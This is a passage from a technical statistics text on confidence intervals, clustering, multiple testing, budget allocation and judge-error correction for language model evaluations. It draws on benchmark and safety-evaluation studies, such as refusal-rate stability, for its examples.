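A lack of significant results after Holm's correction may therefore provide no information about the models. Evaluators should calculate the smallest attainable p-value before collecting data, and name one main comparison if the design supports only one.

There is also a correction that doesn't raise the minimum. Ritzwoller and colleagues trace the use of permutation for multiple testing to Westfall and Young's work of 1993 and note that joint methods can gain power over Holm's by accounting for the dependence between tests. If a judge marks several behaviours on the same prompts, one version works as follows:

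1. Divide each behaviour's average difference by the root mean square of its prompt differences, so that common and rare behaviours are on the same scale.
2. Flip the signs of the prompts, using the same pattern for all behaviours at once.
3. Record the largest absolute value among the behaviours for each pattern.
4. The adjusted p-value of a behaviour is the share of patterns whose largest value is at least as large as that behaviour's own.

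With six prompts, the smallest possible adjusted p-value remains 2/64 however many behaviours are tested. A behaviour reaches it only if no other behaviour produces a value as large under any of the other 62 patterns. Adding behaviours therefore still reduces power, but it no longer makes a finding impossible.

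## Simulation studies of interval coverage and false positives

Some of the intervals above have proven coverage, but the t interval, the cluster bootstrap and the survey intervals are approximations. We can't tell from their formulas how accurate they are with ten prompts, so we measure their coverage by simulation. The analyst chooses a true rate, generates thousands of datasets with that rate, computes an interval from each and counts how many intervals contain the true rate. This can't be done with a real model because nobody knows its true rate. If a method's coverage is 95%, an estimate of that coverage from 2,000 datasets has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

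A simulation's results apply only to data like the data it simulated. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Korn and Graubard supported their survey interval with limited simulations. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes a 1999 gambling survey in New Zealand whose analysts wanted to use that interval for rates of 1.3% and 0.5%. They hesitated because their survey, unlike the simulated ones, had small clusters and widely varying weights. The same concern applies to language model evaluations when a simulation draws the prompts' rates from a smooth curve but the model being evaluated refuses most prompts every time.

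### Independent responses

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with N = 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each N, 80,000 in all. They repeated the simulation with five random seeds and got standard errors of about 0.001 or less.

With independent answers, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time at N = 100. The ordinary bootstrap also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, given by the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses) distribution.

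Much of the Wald interval's shortfall comes from datasets with no hits or all hits, where the interval has zero width and can't contain the true rate. When the true rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every number of hits from 0 to N is equally likely. At N = 100, these two results are therefore 2 of the 101 possible results, and they account for 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses. They are much more common with fewer questions, making up half of all datasets at N = 3, where an exact calculation puts the Wald interval's average coverage at 50%.

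An average over evenly spread rates says little about rare behaviours, because only a twentieth of the rates are below 5%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran fixed true rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 datasets each. A rate of 0.95 is the mirror image of a rate of 0.05, for which the binomial formula gives the exact coverage:

| Independent responses | Wald | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 10 responses, true rates spread evenly | 77% | 95% |
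| 10 responses, true rate 5% | 40% | 91% |
| 100 responses, true rate 5% | 88% | 97% |

With ten responses and a true rate of 5%, 60% of datasets contain no hits, so the Wald interval fails at least that often.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two models. When the models answered different questions, the normal interval for the difference had far too little coverage at small N, while intervals based on Fisher's exact test were too wide. When both models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had coverage well below the nominal level at small N. Their Bayesian interval for this case represents each pair of answers as two correlated normal variables and counts a positive value as a correct answer. It had better coverage, but its prior assumes that the correlation between the models is probably positive. Neither simulation included repeated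 responses to one prompt or a permutation test, so neither tests the paired methods of the previous section.

### Clustered responses and the hierarchical Bayesian interval

The clustered simulation used groups of questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. It drew each group's rate from the Beta model with the parameter d described earlier. The same model applies to several responses to one prompt.

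In Bowyer and colleagues' plots, both the naive Wald interval and the one with Miller's clustered standard error had too little coverage in small samples. The clustered standard error corrects the sample size but keeps the Wald interval's other defects, as an exact calculation for the extreme case of ρ = 1 shows. In that case, the clustered standard error becomes the Wald formula with the number of prompts as N, so ten prompts give an average coverage of 77%, as in the table, however many responses each one has.

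Only the hierarchical Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size. An analyst can compute it in four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of an overall rate and a d from their priors. The rate is uniform between 0 and 1, and d has an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed hits in every cluster. The formula is the beta-binomial distribution, which averages over the clusters' unknown rates.
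3. Draw from the 10,000 overall rates with replacement, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates drawn.

The calculation takes a fraction of a second, and the code is about 20 lines of Python.

The interval's success in the main simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the datasets from the same prior that their analysis assumes. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value in 95% of datasets by definition, so any correct program would achieve that coverage, apart from simulation error.

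Their further tests are more informative. They drew the overall rates from other distributions, including one centred near 0.83 and another near 0.17, or fixed them at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level. But they never changed the distribution of d, which determines the strength of the clustering.

The prior on d assumes strong clustering. Since ρ = 1/(1 + d), the median ρ is 0.59, and the chance of a ρ below 0.1 is about 1 in 8,000. Only 8% of the prior lies below 0.28, the value that Miller's figures imply for the MGSM mathematics test. With many prompts the data outweigh the prior. With ten prompts and no hits, they can't. For ten prompts with ten harmless responses each, numerical integration gives these upper limits:

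| Assumption about clustering | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| d exponential with mean 10 (median ρ of 0.13) | 0.13 |
| d exponential with mean 1, as in Bowyer and colleagues | 0.20 |
| No assumption (the exact limit for 0 in 10) | 0.31 |

An evaluator can justify either prior, and the choice changes the limit by half. If real clustering is weaker than the prior implies, the interval is too wide, which only reduces precision. If clustering is stronger, the interval can be too narrow. For example, suppose 21% of prompts always trigger a behaviour and the rest never do. About 9% of batches of ten prompts then contain no triggering prompt, and the upper limit of 0.20 for those batches falls just below the true rate, so coverage can't exceed 91%.

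The hierarchical interval is still a reasonable choice when the evaluator states the prior and also reports the result under a second prior. Its most useful property is that its width is never zero.

### Frequentist intervals that already existed

Survey statisticians and biostatisticians had already compared several frequentist intervals for clustered data by simulation when Bowyer and colleagues wrote that none was readily available.

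Dean and Pagano, in *Evaluating Confidence Interval Methods for Binomial Proportions in Clustered Surveys* (2015), compared seven intervals on simulated data modelled on immunization surveys, which typically visit 30 clusters of seven children. Besides the Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, they included:

- the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds roughly two hits and two misses before applying the Wald formula;
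- the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval that adds half a hit and half a miss;
- the logit and arcsine intervals, which compute the limits on a transformed scale and convert them back.

The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson, Agresti-Coull and Jeffreys versions used the effective sample size. The Wald interval often fell short of nominal coverage, and Dean and Pagano advise against the arcsine interval for similar reasons. The Wilson, Jeffreys, Agresti-Coull and logit intervals generally did well. When ρ was high and the rate was below 10% or above 90%, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson did best. In other cases, Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. The simulation also confirmed that the adjustment for the number of clusters, step 2 of the Korn-Graubard recipe above, matters.

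Franco, Little and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested seven alternatives to the Wald interval in the same way. They note that the Wald interval, which is used in the largest US household survey, the American Community Survey, often has markedly low coverage and a lower limit below 0 for small proportions and moderate samples. In biostatistics, *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* proposes two further intervals for clustered yes-or-no data and compares them with existing ones, including two from survey research.

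The size of these effects is easy to calculate in the extreme case. Take 30 prompts with seven responses each, ρ = 1 and a true rate of 5%. The number of prompts that trigger the behaviour is then binomial, so the coverage needs no simulation:

| Interval | Sample size used | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Wald or Wilson | 210 responses | 60% |
| Wald with clustered standard error | 30 prompts | 78% |
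| Wilson | 30 | 94% |
| Agresti-Coull | 30 | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 30 | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 210 when there are no hits | 30 or 210 | 77% |

The last row shows the effect of the software convention, described earlier, of using the number of responses as the effective sample size when there are no hits. Here, 21% of samples have no hits. Their upper limit is 0.017 instead of 0.116, so the interval always misses the true rate of 5%. This default removes the entire advantage over the Wald interval. Dean and Pagano discuss rules for limiting the effective sample size when the standard error is 0. For judged rates with an unknown ρ, the number of prompts is the safe substitute.

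Software for computing confidence intervals for survey proportions has existed for years, so the remark about readily available methods was wrong. The R function *svyciprop* computes such intervals, and its documentation cites both Korn and Graubard and Dean and Pagano. SAS offers Agresti-Coull, Jeffreys, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits adapted to survey designs. The omission is partly understandable because surveys rarely have as few clusters as the smallest simulated evaluations, and good results with 30 clusters don't establish good coverage with five or ten.

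Medical trials in a few hospitals come closer to that situation. *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* simulated 1,000 datasets per scenario, with an outcome rate of 15% in the control group and a ρ of 0.08. The intervals came from generalized estimating equations, a regression method whose standard errors allow for clustering. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect 85–87% of the time with four centres and about 92% with ten centres of 50 patients. A small-sample correction related to CR2 restored good coverage in most scenarios. These intervals are for a ratio of two groups' rates, so the numbers don't carry over exactly to a single judged rate, but theory gives similar values for an average. If the prompts' rates were normally distributed, an interval with Miller's standard error and the multiplier 1.96 would cover the true average 81%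 of the time with four prompts and 90% with ten.

Coverage looks much better in simulations with more prompts and weak clustering. In a test by the job site Indeed, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value 94.8% to 95.8% of the time with 100 to 400 inputs and five runs each, but ρ was only about 0.025.

### Clusters inferred from the wording of prompts

All these methods require the evaluator to know which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a paper accepted at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, infer the clusters from the prompts' wording. They first convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They then:

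1. draw a possible number of clusters from a prior;
2. sort the prompts into that many clusters by the similarity of their embeddings;
3. give each cluster a single success rate with a uniform prior, and update it with the cluster's results;
4. average the cluster rates with equal weights;
5. repeat this many times and weight each draw by how well its clustering explains the results.

They tested the method on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, using four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for security weaknesses. The method predicted held-out results with 4–73% less error than their baselines. Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

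The experiment doesn't measure coverage, because the true rates of the two models are unknown. A method can predict results for similar prompts well and still give too narrow an interval for new kinds of prompt. The published intervals give reason to suspect this. Correcting for dependence between prompts should normally widen an interval for a population, but the new method's intervals are narrower than the naive ones in every comparison. For Mamba on prompts asking for terminal control codes, the naive interval is [0.22, 0.40], and the new method with neural embeddings gives [0.24, 0.28].

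The reason is that step 4 averages over only the clusters found in the data. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about those clusters' rates and about how to divide the prompts, but it doesn't allow for the chance that another set of prompts would contain other clusters. It treats the clusters as fixed, just as an interval for a fixed battery treats the prompts as fixed.

Weighting clusters equally also changes the quantity being estimated. In the same example, the estimated success rate is 0.31 without clustering, 0.26 with inferred clusters and 0.20 with clusters labelled by people. These estimates can differ without any of them being biased, because a cluster of twenty near-identical prompts counts twenty times as much as a single prompt in the first estimate and the same as a single prompt in the last. An evaluator should decide which average fits the claim before looking at the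 results.

The prior on the number of clusters is also narrower than Llewellyn and colleagues suggest when they call it relatively diffuse. For 58 prompts, it has a mean of 30 clusters and a standard deviation of about 5. Even 10,000 draws will almost never include one with fewer than ten clusters, so if the 58 prompts were variations on four requests, the method could not detect it.

The first half of the method may be more useful than the second. An evaluator could group prompts by their embeddings, check the groups by eye, and use them as the clusters in a survey interval or a prompt-unit bound.

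### False positives when everyone sees the same paraphrases

For tests, the counterpart of coverage is the false positive rate. An analyst measures it by repeatedly comparing two arms that don't differ and counting how often the test gives a significant result. With a 5% threshold, the rate should be at most 5%.

Helm and Priebe measured false positives with real model outputs. They wrote 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers and divided them into two halves, as if the halves were different messages. Language models playing 100 shoppers of varied ages, jobs and incomes then answered whether they would be interested in the product. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant difference is a false positive. The experiment took 1.5 million requests across ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families.

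Two standard tests treat the shoppers as independent. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each message, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the strength of their preferences. In some settings, both tests found a difference more than 80% of the time when sneakers were compared with sneakers.

Helm and Priebe's statistical model explains this. Each shopper has a basic probability of answering yes, and each paraphrase shifts that probability by an amount common to all shoppers and an amount specific to each shopper. Let r be the share of the variance of these shifts that comes from the common amount. (Helm and Priebe call it ρ, but it is not the intraclass correlation used above.) For the nine models that gave varied answers, r was between 0.09 and 0.48.

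A common shift doesn't show up as variation between shoppers. With N shoppers and total variance V, a test across shoppers assumes that the average difference has a variance of (1 − r)V/N. The true variance is rV + (1 − r)V/N. Dividing the second by the first gives

true variance / assumed variance = 1 + Nr/(1 − r)

This is a design effect in which the paraphrases are the clusters and the shoppers are the repeated responses. With r = 0.45 and no other noise, a normal approximation predicts that the false positive rate rises with the number of shoppers, from 52% with ten to 76% with 50 and 83% with 100. The number of paraphrases doesn't appear in the formula, because averaging over more of them reduces both variances by the same factor.

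The measured rates for the sign test mostly follow this pattern:

| Model | 10 shoppers | 50 shoppers | 50 shoppers, twice the paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 18% | 54% | 56% |
| Mistral 14B | 20% | 59% | 59% |
| Qwen 8B | 28% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen 14B | 32% | 68% | 71% |

These runs used five answers for each combination of shopper and paraphrase, and five paraphrases per message in the first two columns. With so few answers, random variation obscures part of the common shift, which is one reason the rates are lower than the formula's. Doubling the answers to ten raised most of the rates slightly.

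Helm and Priebe's alternative, which averages over shoppers and flips the signs of the paraphrase differences, had false-positive rates of at most 8% in every setting they tabulate. Each figure comes from 200 random subsamples and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 8% is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

Adding paraphrases helped much more than repeating questions in the real comparison of sneakers with boots. With 50 shoppers, Helm and Priebe tried five paraphrases with 20 answers each and 20 paraphrases with five answers each, so both designs used the same number of answers. The second design raised the share of significant results from 17% to 57% for Mistral Large, from 29% to 90% for Qwen 32B and from 67% to 100% for Qwen 14B. In simulations of eight ways to divide a fixed number of answers, the design with ten times as many paraphrases as shoppers or repeated answers was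 nearly always best.

### Where the theorems fail

The false-positive rate of Helm and Priebe's test is at most the chosen threshold, which is what an evaluator needs. Their second theorem states that the rate exactly equals the threshold, for every threshold and any number of paraphrases, but this can't be true of a test with few possible p-values. At the 5% level, a complete enumeration with five paraphrases never rejects, as the previous section showed, so the false-positive rate is 0. The rate is 3.1% with six paraphrases and 4.9% with ten.

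This makes it unclear how Helm and Priebe got significant results with five paraphrases, including the 67% for Qwen 14B. Chance in drawing the random sign flips can't explain the 67%. Their p-value omits the add-one correction, so it can fall below 0.05, but even if all five differences have the same sign, 100 random flips give a p-value of 0.05 or less only 40% of the time, and 1,000 flips only about 6% of the time. The results would fit a label permutation test better, since dividing ten paraphrases into two groups of five allows p-values down to 0.008. Such a test would also suit the data, because no sneaker paraphrase corresponds to a particular boot paraphrase. Whatever the explanation, evaluators who run the published algorithm with five paraphrases shouldn't expect the published power.

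The first theorem states that the sign test always rejects too often when r is above 0. It has a similar problem with small numbers of shoppers, since a sign test on two shoppers can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.5. The theorem also doesn't follow from the model as written. The equations give messages A and B the same shift for each paraphrase number. When the messages don't differ, these shifts cancel in each shopper's difference, leaving only independent noise, and the sign test is valid. In the experiment, A and B had different paraphrases, whose shifts don't cancel, so the model needs separate shifts for each message.

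That change undermines the third theorem, which states that the test's power approaches 1 as shoppers are added, for any fixed number of paraphrases. With shared shifts, this holds for six or more paraphrases, because every paraphrase difference eventually has the same sign as the true effect. With separate shifts, some paraphrase differences can keep the wrong sign however many shoppers answer, and the power levels off below 1. The first theorem requires separate shifts, so it and the third can't both describe the same survey. The data point to separate shifts. For Mistral 3B with 20 paraphrases, the share of significant results was 42% with ten shoppers and 35% with 50.

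## Clustering and coverage measured on real benchmark results

A simulation has to assume how rates vary between prompts. An analyst with a large set of real results can avoid that assumption by treating the whole set as the population and its overall score as the true value. The analyst can then draw many small evaluations from the set and count how many of their intervals contain that score. Guang Qiu does this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*.

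Qiu's study clusters prompts by source, so its ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same source, such as two mathematics problems generated from one template. This differs from the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, and a benchmark can have a high value of one and a low value of the other.

### A hundred problems from a hundred templates, or from ten

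The GSM-Symbolic pool contains 250 templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 school mathematics questions. Qiu took 20 problems from each template and ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 64 times on each problem. Each trial evaluation used 100 problems, with 16 attempts at each and a fixed mix of difficulty levels, so only the number of templates varied between evaluations. The score is pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed, which is calculated the same way as a judged rate.

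| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval in this table treats the 100 problems as independent, and its standard error stays near 3.4 points in every design. That is slightly too large with 100 templates, because each evaluation uses a large share of the pool's templates and so varies less than independent draws would. With ten templates, it is little more than a third of the true standard deviation. Templates account for about three quarters of the variance between problems (ρ ≈ 0.74), so a second problem from the same template adds little information. Going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about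 2%.

The template bootstrap correctly resamples whole templates, but in the last design the three difficulty levels have only four, three and three of them. Resampling so few within a level understates their variance by a quarter to a third. That alone would reduce coverage to about 90% if the scores were normally distributed, and noise in the estimated variance probably explains most of the remaining shortfall.

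### Forty programming tasks from one or two repositories

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu collected the public results of 129 systems, each with one attempt per task, and drew 40-task evaluations from them. Results within a repository are much less alike than results within a template. The median ρ across systems is 0.034, and it falls to 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty, so similar difficulty accounts for much of the resemblance within a repository.

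With 20 tasks per repository, even a ρ of 0.034 gives a design effect of 1.65. The measured standard deviation is 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. By Qiu's calculation, those 40 clustered tasks give about as much precision as 26 random ones. Drawing repositories with equal probability also biases the score downward by 3 to 4 points relative to the full benchmark.

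The repository bootstrap interval covers the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository it never does, because every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. The 53% is close to the theoretical value for two repositories. If their rates are independent and normally distributed, an interval from the percentiles of the resampled scores covers the true score half the time, and one built from the standard deviation of those scores covers it 60% of the time. The naive interval, which ignores clustering, still covers the true score 83% of the time with one repository.

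### Borrowing a design effect from other data

Qiu proposes widening the naive interval using a design effect estimated on other data. For ten problems from each of ten templates, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. This increases 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2.

Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic by estimating ρ from the templates of 15 original questions and checking coverage on the templates of the other 85, over 20 random splits. Coverage was between 93% and 98% on the designs with few templates. For SWE-bench, Qiu estimated ρ from ten randomly chosen systems, and coverage for the other 119 was 94% to 95%, even with a single repository. Using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. These results are better than the bootstrap's because the borrowed ρ contains information about sources that the evaluation didn't include.

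GSM-Symbolic involved one model, so it doesn't show that one model's ρ suits another. The SWE-bench systems had individual values of ρ from about 0.007 to 0.073, even though they often share underlying models. A borrowed ρ describes a typical system, so an evaluator should re-estimate it once the new results are in, if they include enough sources.

The correction also failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across splits. Qiu suspects that a pilot with four problems per template is too small for such a score, but can't rule out a fault in the formula. Safety evaluators who count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works use the same kind of score, so they have reason to distrust a borrowed design effect until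 someone tests it on their data.

Qiu also reports that the first version of the analysis mistakenly divided the templates between pilot and test sets separately within each difficulty level. Templates at different levels come from the same 100 questions, so most of the pilot's questions also appeared in the test set. Correcting this left the pass@1 results unchanged and lowered coverage for pass@16, from 80% to 76% with ten templates. An evaluator whose prompts are variations on seed requests should likewise keep all variations of one request in the same set.

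A borrowed ρ can also help plan an evaluation, but the simple formula is less accurate for that. It predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates will be 2.77 times that with 100, but the measured ratio is 3.52. The 100-template design uses a large part of a finite pool, which makes its score unusually stable. Qiu's finite-population corrections raised the prediction to 3.49. The appropriate factor for widening an interval is still 2.77, because the naive standard error does not include such a correction.

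Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for a single evaluation of 100 problems, so a pilot is hard to justify if the evaluator uses it only once. It is worthwhile when a team evaluates many versions of a model on the same benchmark, or when earlier results are already public.

### Shared sources or a changing mix

A design effect can predict the spread fairly well even when shared sources aren't the cause. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each evaluation used problems from only 12 of the 35 groups, ρ was 0.40, the formula predicted a spread 3.14 times the baseline against a measured 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. The extra spread came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulties, not from a hidden source shared by problems within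 a group. When Qiu kept the mix the same in every evaluation, the extra spread disappeared and the naive interval covered 99%.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. A gap between models next to each other in the ranking counts as resolved if the test has enough questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Treating the questions as independent leaves four of the nine gaps unresolved, and treating the subjects as clusters leaves six. Six is the right count if the 14 subjects represent a wider population of subjects. Four is closer if every future version of the test would have the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, because subject is then part of the design.

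Reading passages and translated problems are more clearly shared sources. Miller measured how much the standard error grows on two reading tests in addition to MGSM. It was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP and 1.10 times on RACE-H. The ratios and average group sizes imply rough values of ρ:

| Benchmark | Prompts grouped by | Average prompts per group | ρ between prompts in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
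| GSM-Symbolic | template | 20 | 0.74 |
| DROP | passage | 16 | about 0.5 |
| MGSM | problem, in ten languages | 10 | about 0.3 |
| RACE-H | passage | 3 | about 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repository | 42 | 0.034 |

The two reading tests differ by a factor of five, so knowing that questions share a passage is not enough to guess ρ.

### When the prompt-unit bound is too narrow

The proof of the prompt-unit bound requires independent prompts, and the bound is not conservative for the results in GSM-Symbolic. With 100 problems, the binomial standard error is at most 5 points, its value at a rate of 0.5, but the measured standard deviation with ten templates is 9.24 points. An interval of at most about ±10 points would therefore contain the true score roughly 70% of the time.

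Even the weak clustering in SWE-bench can push the standard error above the binomial maximum. For forty tasks that maximum is 7.9 points, and the measured standard error with two repositories is 9.0. Since each system attempted each task once, using the number of tasks as the sample size does not widen the naive interval.

Counting sources fixes this. Ten templates give a maximum standard error of 15.8 points, well above the measured 9.24. Safety prompts often come from a few templates too, for example when an evaluator makes 200 prompts by placing 50 harmful requests into the same four role-play scenarios. Neither 200 nor 50 is then clearly the right n, because results may vary with the scenario as well as the request. For a claim about new scenarios, the cautious choice is n = 4, but that will make almost any interval too wide to be useful, so it is better to write more scenarios.

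### How much responses to one prompt resemble each other

The largest direct measurements of ρ among repeated responses come from tests of ability. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran systems 64 times on each question of GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks with tools, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, ρ was between 0.56 and 0.77 at the two easier levels. At the hardest level, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which solved only 7% of the tasks, and 0.63 for GPT-5. On FRAMES, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.74 for eight systems.

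Their estimates are slightly too high with few runs because they use the raw variance of the question averages, which includes response noise. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, the published ρ falls from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Adding the noise expected with two runs to the 64-run figures gives a ρ of about 0.64, so this error explains nearly all of the decline. Subtracting the noise, as in the calculation for arm A, avoids the problem.

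The paper also gives a standard error formula that treats every run as independent. For the same 53 questions, the formula would give an interval of ±1.4 points. The published interval is ±8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the question averages. Readers should use the published intervals rather than the formula.

Safety evaluations rarely report ρ. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from frontier developers and found none that describes the dependence between responses.

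*The Granularity Gap* reports the closest direct measurement for a safety-related behaviour, a ρ of 0.171 for flattery by Gemini models. That figure pools eight model variants and three guardrail conditions. Differences between models add to the variation within each prompt, so the ρ for a single model is probably higher. The ρ of 0.258 in *Who Gets Named*, which isn't a safety study, pools four models in the same way.

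In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen doesn't report ρ, but the published figures allow a rough lower bound. Two responses to the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the overall refusal rate. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, the share of prompts with any disagreement and the average size of the majority imply that at most 13.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt disagree. With a refusal rate of 79.3%, independent responses would disagree 33% of the time, so ρ is at least 1 − 0.135/0.33, or about 0.59.

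| Model | Refusal rate | ρ at temperature 0, at least | ρ at temperature 1.0, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.56 | 0.27 |

These values are approximate because the refusal rates are averages over all four temperatures. They suggest that ρ is often higher than in arm A (0.40 to 0.43, depending on the estimator) when a battery mixes requests that a model always refuses with requests it sometimes answers. At ρ = 0.6, ten responses to one prompt give about as much information as 1.6 independent responses. A battery of only borderline prompts would probably have a lower ρ, because its prompts differ less from each other. Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category for Llama. For 89% of them, fewer than 80% of the 20 responses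 agreed.

The values at temperature 0 are below 1 partly because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable and partly because the judge is inconsistent. Even at that setting, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds.

Repeating a prompt also doesn't show how the model would respond to other wordings of it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests in a standard English wording with reformulations of them. Across five models, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe response in the standard wording got an unsafe one in at least one other form. Resampling the standard wording five times at temperature 0 exposed no new failures in 370 cases. The study's design partly explains this contrast, since repeats at temperature 0 are nearly identical and each added wording is another chance to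 find a failure. A fairer comparison would repeat the standard wording at the temperature that users get. Still, an evaluator who wants to make claims about requests in general should use some of the samples for rewordings and keep all wordings of a request in the same cluster.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

Arm A has a variance of about 0.073 between prompts and 0.096 within them. With n prompts and m responses to each, the squared standard error is 0.073/n + 0.096/(nm). The second term depends only on the total number of responses, so for a fixed total the evaluator can reduce only the first term, by using more prompts. For 100 responses:

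| Prompts × responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 0.125 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.068 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.049 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.041 |

Collecting one response to each of 100 prompts is more than twice as precise as arm A's design. It also makes the ordinary Wilson interval correct without an estimate of ρ, provided the prompts are independent. Collecting two responses per prompt is somewhat less precise, but it lets the evaluator estimate ρ for planning later studies.

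Mustahsan and colleagues give the same advice and illustrate it with an example in which the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. The largest ratio in their own measurements is 3.4, which corresponds to ρ = 0.77. The advice holds whatever the ratio, which affects only the size of the gain.

Good prompts take time to write and check, while another response costs a few cents or less. Suppose a new prompt costs c times as much as a response. Multiplying the variance by the total cost and minimising over m gives the best number of responses per prompt:

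m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With arm A's variances and c = 20, the best number of responses per prompt is about 5. It falls to between 3 and 4 at ρ = 0.6 and rises to about 20 at ρ = 0.05. Ten responses per prompt would be best for arm A only if a prompt cost about 75 times as much as a response.

Extra prompts also reduce the standard error less when they share sources. If half of arm A's variance between prompts lay between templates, 100 prompts from ten templates would give a standard error of about 0.071, compared with 0.041 for 100 unrelated prompts. An evaluator who generates prompts from a few templates may therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

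Repeated responses help more when comparing two arms on the same prompts, because much of the variation between prompts cancels. Wang found across many benchmarks that response noise in such comparisons usually exceeds the variation between questions. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from response noise. Averaging several responses per question can therefore reveal much smaller differences between models without adding questions.

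Arms A and B are an extreme case, with an estimated variation between prompts of zero, because their ten differences have a variance of 0.015 and response noise alone would be expected to produce about 0.020. If that estimate is right, 100 responses per arm would give a standard error of about 0.045 for the difference, however the evaluator divided them among prompts. But ten prompts can't establish that the variation is zero, so adding new prompts is still safer than collecting more responses to the same ones.

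## Errors of the judge

Every interval and test so far concerns the judged rate, but the behaviour itself may be more or less common because judges make mistakes. Arm A's 20 marks could come from a model that shows the behaviour 15% of the time or 25% of the time. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator also needs labels from a more trusted source, usually people, for some of the responses.

### From the judged rate to the rate of the behaviour

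Sensitivity is the probability that the judge marks a response yes when it truly shows the behaviour. Specificity is the probability that the judge marks a response no when it doesn't. Both depend on the whole marking rule, including any score thresholds like Nadaf's. If p is the true rate of the behaviour, the yes marks consist of correctly detected cases and false alarms:

judged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity)(1 − p)

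Solving for p gives

p = (judged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose marks are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so that J is 0.88. Arm A's judged rate of 0.20 becomes 0.18/0.88, or 0.205. A judged rate of 0.02 becomes 0, because false alarms alone would produce it.

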